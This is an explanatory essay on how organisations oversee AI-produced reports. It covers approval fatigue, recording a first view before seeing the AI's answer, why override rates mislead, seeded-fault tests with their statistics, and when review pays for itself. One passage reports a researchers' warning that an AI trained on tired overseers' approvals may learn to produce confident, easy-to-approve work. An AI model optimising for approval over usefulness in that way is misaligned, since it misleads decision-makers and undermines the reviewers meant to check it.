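This order is the reverse of the unadjusted one, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate. The adjusted model also reverses which tasks people found hard, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in one of the two analyses. If the error is in the adjusted model, the assumptions group would have scored 67 per cent and the control group 48 per cent. But the paper gives conflicting results on whether even that gap could be due to chance. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is a poor reason to buy software with such a step built in.

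People's opinions of the steps would not have shown how well they worked. Participants who did both steps rated them more helpful than participants who did only one, but did not catch significantly more faults. Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people who had tried each step separately. Six preferred the assumptions step, four preferred the what-if step, and one preferred neither, complaining that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". Another noticed, while looking for assumptions, that a plan favoured one stakeholder's point of view, which the task description had not asked for. The housing analyst missed this kind of misfit, but this is a single remark. The main experiment mostly measured whether people caught errors rather than this kind of misfit, since everyone had a full task description to check the plan against.

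Some designers have the AI challenge its user throughout the work with what they call provocations. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two prototypes. ArtBot discusses paintings and might ask whether a person's interpretation would change if the artist had worked during a revolution. Privy helps developers identify privacy risks in an AI product and phrases possible remedies as questions for them to answer. Both require people to contribute their own thoughts before getting more help.

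Thirteen people tried ArtBot, and 12 tried the AI version of Privy. Participants often paused to think, and some said the questions raised points they had not considered. Others were mildly frustrated because they had expected answers. Experts sometimes found the questions condescending, while novices sometimes treated the system as an authority, a serious drawback in a tool meant to make people more critical. Von Davier and colleagues believe that questions drawn from a field's own knowledge work better than a general "Why?", but they describe this as speculation and did not compare the two. A provocation for the housing analyst might be "Which of the director's options does this section help her choose between?", which he could ask himself without any software.

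When AI agents ask permission for each action, people who approve dozens of routine requests stop reading them, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more generally that overseeing agents wears down the attention, judgment and skill it requires. They want developers to design agents around overseers' needs, and employers to organise the work so that overseers stay capable.

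They propose that the organisation decide in advance which actions need a person's approval while an agent is working. The agent would finish a logical unit of work and present it as a batch, and software would check anything that doesn't require judgment. Before a consequential action, the agent would stop for explicit verification and perhaps offer alternatives instead of a single recommendation. The interface could also prompt the person at that point to state the assumption behind their approval, or the evidence that would change their mind.

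In the housing case, the city could let the agent search and calculate freely but require approval before it drops an option from the brief or substitutes general research for placement records it cannot find. This would reserve the analyst's attention for changes to the question. The approval rule would fail if the agent did not detect that it had changed the question. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about automation and attention, but their position paper reports no experiment.

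### A first view before seeing the AI's

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. Otherwise the recommendation becomes the starting point for the reviewer's judgment, an effect psychologists call anchoring. This record also lets the organisation see later how often reviewers changed their minds and whether they were right to.

This proposal seems to suit experts best, because a non-expert may have no view to record. Before reading the report, the analyst can't estimate how well outreach works, but he can write down what the report would have to contain for the director to use it. That requires no knowledge of housing research. If he had written "placements that lasted, reasons for missed targets, whether we can extend", he would probably have noticed that the review covered none of them.

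Writing down a first view takes time, and people under pressure may write something careless or look at the AI's answer first. A confident but mistaken first view can also lead a reviewer to reject good work. A measure that makes people overturn more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, can lower the quality of what they pass on, so the earlier calculation of how good a reviewer must be applies here too.

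The reviewer then needs to check the report against both the brief and the sources, preferably starting with the brief. For each option, he looks for a sentence that could move the director towards it or away from it. If he finds none, he can return the report without checking any citations. Otherwise, he should check the sources for those sentences most carefully. This takes less time than checking everything and focuses his effort on the errors that would do most harm.

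*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for selective checking. It reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded students' answers. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer they expected the AI to grade unfairly. They also wanted a clear explanation of their role. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task, so they don't show which approach catches more errors.

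Adding a second reviewer may help less than it appears to. Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who work from the same documents all lack the information those documents omit, regardless of how many there are or whether they are people or AI agents. Two analysts working from the director's one-line request would both approve the housing review. A second reviewer is more useful if she knows something the first doesn't, as the director's deputy or an outreach worker would.

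### What the decision-maker used

On the following Monday, the analyst can ask the director which part of the report she used, what she had to find out elsewhere and what she skipped. This takes five minutes and gives him feedback that most reviewers in the experiments lacked. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis offers tentative evidence that feedback helps people work with AI, but it concerned feedback on right and wrong answers, so extending the finding to judging a decision-maker's needs is an inference.

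Krentsel and colleagues recommend revising the requirements after a failure as well as repairing the product. If three directors in a row had to look up a notice period themselves, the organisation should add notice periods to its standard brief. Otherwise each analyst will have to find out separately that directors need them.

However, directors may politely call a report useful when they never opened it. The analyst should therefore ask which sentence mattered, because a director who didn't read the report will struggle to name one. He also shouldn't judge the report by how the contract turned out, since a good analysis can precede a bad result. If the director used the report only to defend a decision she had already made, her satisfaction doesn't show whether it could have informed her choice.

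People's approval of a report is weaker feedback than their use of it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI system trained on approvals from tired overseers may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that people can skim. They present this feedback loop as possible but have not observed it.

### Practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that people regularly do the task without AI to keep the expertise they need to evaluate its output. An employer could rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work, enforce breaks, and share long or high-stakes oversight among several people. It could also stop rewarding people for how much they approve, and assign approvals to people who don't benefit when the work passes.

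The experiments on skill gave mixed results, but some people who had used AI did worse without it, so practising without AI might help. The experiments do not show whether an occasional day without AI would prevent this, or how often people would need one.

The extra time is easier to estimate. IG averages 22 minutes per article with AI and 87 without, so writing one article in ten without AI would raise the average to 28.5 minutes, an increase of about 30 per cent. A manager under pressure will be tempted to cancel the articles written without AI first, or to choose the easiest ones for practice. People may also practise the wrong skill. An analyst who writes every tenth evidence review without AI will stay better at reading studies, but if someone else still sets the question, he gets no practice at working out what it should be. He might learn more by writing the brief alone, then comparing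 it with what the director says she needs.

People who have never done the work need training more than they need help maintaining skills, a problem accounting firms have begun to face. Leaders at KPMG, PwC and EY say that junior staff who skip repetitive tasks may never understand the processes behind them, according to Entrepreneur's *This Common ‘Negative Perception’ Is Holding Back New Graduates*. Deloitte, which is automating much of the same work, says it is hiring record numbers of graduates and investing more than ever in training them. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told The Daily Upside in *Accounting’s AI Boom Is Widening the Experience Gap* that he expects simulations, such as mock audits and tax returns, to make up more of training. He mentions a comparison with pilots, who often learn on a simulator before they fly a real plane.

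Globes' *ביקרנו במחנה שבו KPMG מלמדת רואי חשבון לחשוב בצורה ביקורתית* reports that KPMG has sent nearly 1,000 interns from its audit and assurance divisions to Florida for several days of training in critical thinking and judgment. In a two-hour exercise, groups studied income statements, newspaper articles and an organisational chart to decide whether someone at a bakery had embezzled money. The owner looked suspicious because he had dismissed production workers while planning to expand. So did the bookkeeper, who arrived first every morning and left last. In another exercise, interns had to design a logo while the organisers took away team members and restricted who could use the scissors.

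The bakery case gives interns practice at weighing conflicting evidence without settling on the first suspect, but it also tells them what question to answer. A simulation that teaches interns to judge what a client needs would start with a client who asks for something slightly wrong. An actor playing the bakery's owner might request a review of payroll controls and reveal only if an intern asks that he has to decide by Monday whether to suspend the bookkeeper. The argument for simulations rests largely on the comparison with pilots, so to learn whether they work, a firm would have to compare how trained and untrained interns handle real requests months later.

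### Why override rates mislead

Organisations often judge oversight by the override rate, the share of AI outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes, but this rate does not show whether the reviewer rejected the right outputs. The software records it automatically, and a rate near zero suggests that the reviewer is approving outputs without checking them.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports, of which 100 miss the decision-maker's need, and two reviewers each read all of them.

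| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports rejected, out of 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Sound reports rejected, out of 900 | 20 | 72 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Share of faults detected | 60% | 8% |
| Faulty share of the reports passed on | 4.3% | 10% |

Both reviewers reject 80 reports. Reviewer A more than halves the share of faulty reports that directors receive. Reviewer B rejects 8 per cent of the faulty reports and 8 per cent of the sound ones, as one would expect from rejecting 80 reports at random. Directors who rely on B receive the same proportion of faulty reports as they would without any review, and they miss 72 sound ones.

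Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. Suppose A's rate falls from 8 to 4.5 per cent, so that A now rejects 45 reports in 1,000. The AI may have improved, so that only 40 reports miss the need, and A still catches 24 of them while rejecting 21 sound ones. Or the AI may be no better and A may have started to skim, rejecting 30 of the 100 faulty reports and 15 sound ones.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking override rates together with other signals. An organisation could check whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, or whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signals can help identify what to investigate, but faster reviews don't by themselves show a loss of judgment, because reviewers also get faster as they learn the job. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace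 surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Monitoring can also encourage people to game the measure, for example by leaving a report open during lunch to make the review seem longer.

### Seeded faults

A more direct test is to plant a known defect in the work a reviewer is checking and see whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these defects canaries, and propose that missing one could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining.

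To test whether reviewers can judge what a decision-maker needs, an organisation has to give them some reports that are accurate but answer the wrong question. Planting an invented citation or a wrong total only tests whether they catch errors. The organisation can start with a report that a director has confirmed was useful, then change one line of the brief. If the original brief was about renewing a contract and the altered one is about designing a new service, every figure in the report is still right, but the report no longer helps. Other changes could add an option that the report ignores, or move the deadline to before the report's main proposal could take effect. Someone who knows the decision should confirm that the report doesn't fit the altered brief.

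A reviewer can find all of these by comparing the report with the brief. But the housing analyst had no brief, so the organisation should also seed some requests that don't state the decision. A reviewer passes these tests by asking what the report is for, and someone has to be ready to answer.

The test must include sound reports too, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded fault. The organisation has to withdraw the faulty reports before a director acts on one. It should tell staff that it uses seeded faults, though not which reports contain them, and it will probably get more honest work if it doesn't tie pay to the results. The detection rate may still overstate how well reviewers detect faults in ordinary work. People who know that faults are coming may read more carefully, and a fault invented for a test may be easier to spot than one that arose from a real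 misunderstanding.

Small tests also give very uncertain results. The table shows 95 per cent confidence intervals for a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the seeded faults.

| Seeded faults | Caught | Interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39–78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46–72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% |

A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 seeded faults might have a true detection rate below 40% or above 75%. If each reviewer gets one seeded report a week, testing one person with 100 takes almost two years. Pooling the results of five reviewers shortens this to 20 weeks, but measures only the team's overall detection rate.

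The same arithmetic applies when an organisation tests a new measure. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded faults without decision briefs and 16 of 20 with them. That difference could easily be due to chance. The organisation would need about 80 seeded reports under each arrangement to have a four in five chance of detecting a true rise from 60 to 80 per cent. It should assign briefs at random, preferably to whole teams, because an analyst who has got used to asking about deadlines while filling in a brief will keep asking without one.

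Seeded faults show how well people review work, but not how often real reports fail to give decision-makers what they need. To find that out, the organisation can pick delivered reports at random and ask the decision-makers what they used. This is the only one of these tests that measures the outcome the organisation cares about, but it is a slow way to compare reviewers. If A and B had each passed 100 reports, we would expect about four of A's and ten of B's to be faulty, and chance could produce or hide a difference of that size.

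### When to stop relying on a reviewer

An organisation can work out how good a reviewer must be to repay the cost of reviewing. In an invented example, catching a report that misses the need saves £500, wrongly rejecting a sound one costs £100, and each review takes £20 of staff time. Over 1,000 reports, Reviewer A saves £30,000 by catching faulty reports, loses £2,000 by rejecting sound ones and costs £20,000 in time, a net gain of £8,000. Reviewer B saves £4,000, loses £7,200 and costs the same £20,000, a net loss of £23,200.

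If A rejects 20 sound reports in any case, the review is worthwhile only when A catches at least 44 of the 100 faulty ones. A test with 20 seeded faults can't establish this, because its interval runs from 39 to 78 per cent, but a test with 100 can, because the bottom of its interval is about 50 per cent. An organisation should set such a threshold before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to explain them away. The threshold is much lower where a missed fault could lead to someone losing their home.

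A poor result isn't always a reason to replace the reviewer. If everyone on the team misses the same seeded faults, they may lack a brief, enough time or permission to ring the director, and a new reviewer under the same conditions would miss the faults too. If the others catch them, the reviewer may need training or a different task.

An expert is the right replacement for reviewers who miss faults because they don't know the subject. But experts are expensive, and one who hasn't been told what the decision-maker needs will approve a report that doesn't meet that need as readily as the analyst did. To limit the cost, the organisation could send the expert only the claims on which the decision depends.

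When reviewers understand the subject but keep misjudging what the decision-maker needs, she could question the AI directly. This suits decisions that she understands well and can discuss in one sitting. Someone else should still check the claims she intends to rely on and whether she has left out an objective. In the housing case, the analyst could sit beside the director while she asks, so that he can do some of the typing and hear if she changes her mind.

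An organisation should not use AI for a task when nobody available can check the facts, or whether the work fits the decision-maker's needs, before the decision does harm. The same applies when a proper check would take as long as doing the work. A trainee may need to do a task by hand because that is how people in the job learn what their clients want. Some questions are also quicker to put to a person. If the director wants to know why the contractor missed its targets, the analyst could ring two outreach workers and the night shelter that afternoon, and he would have their phone numbers the next time she asked.
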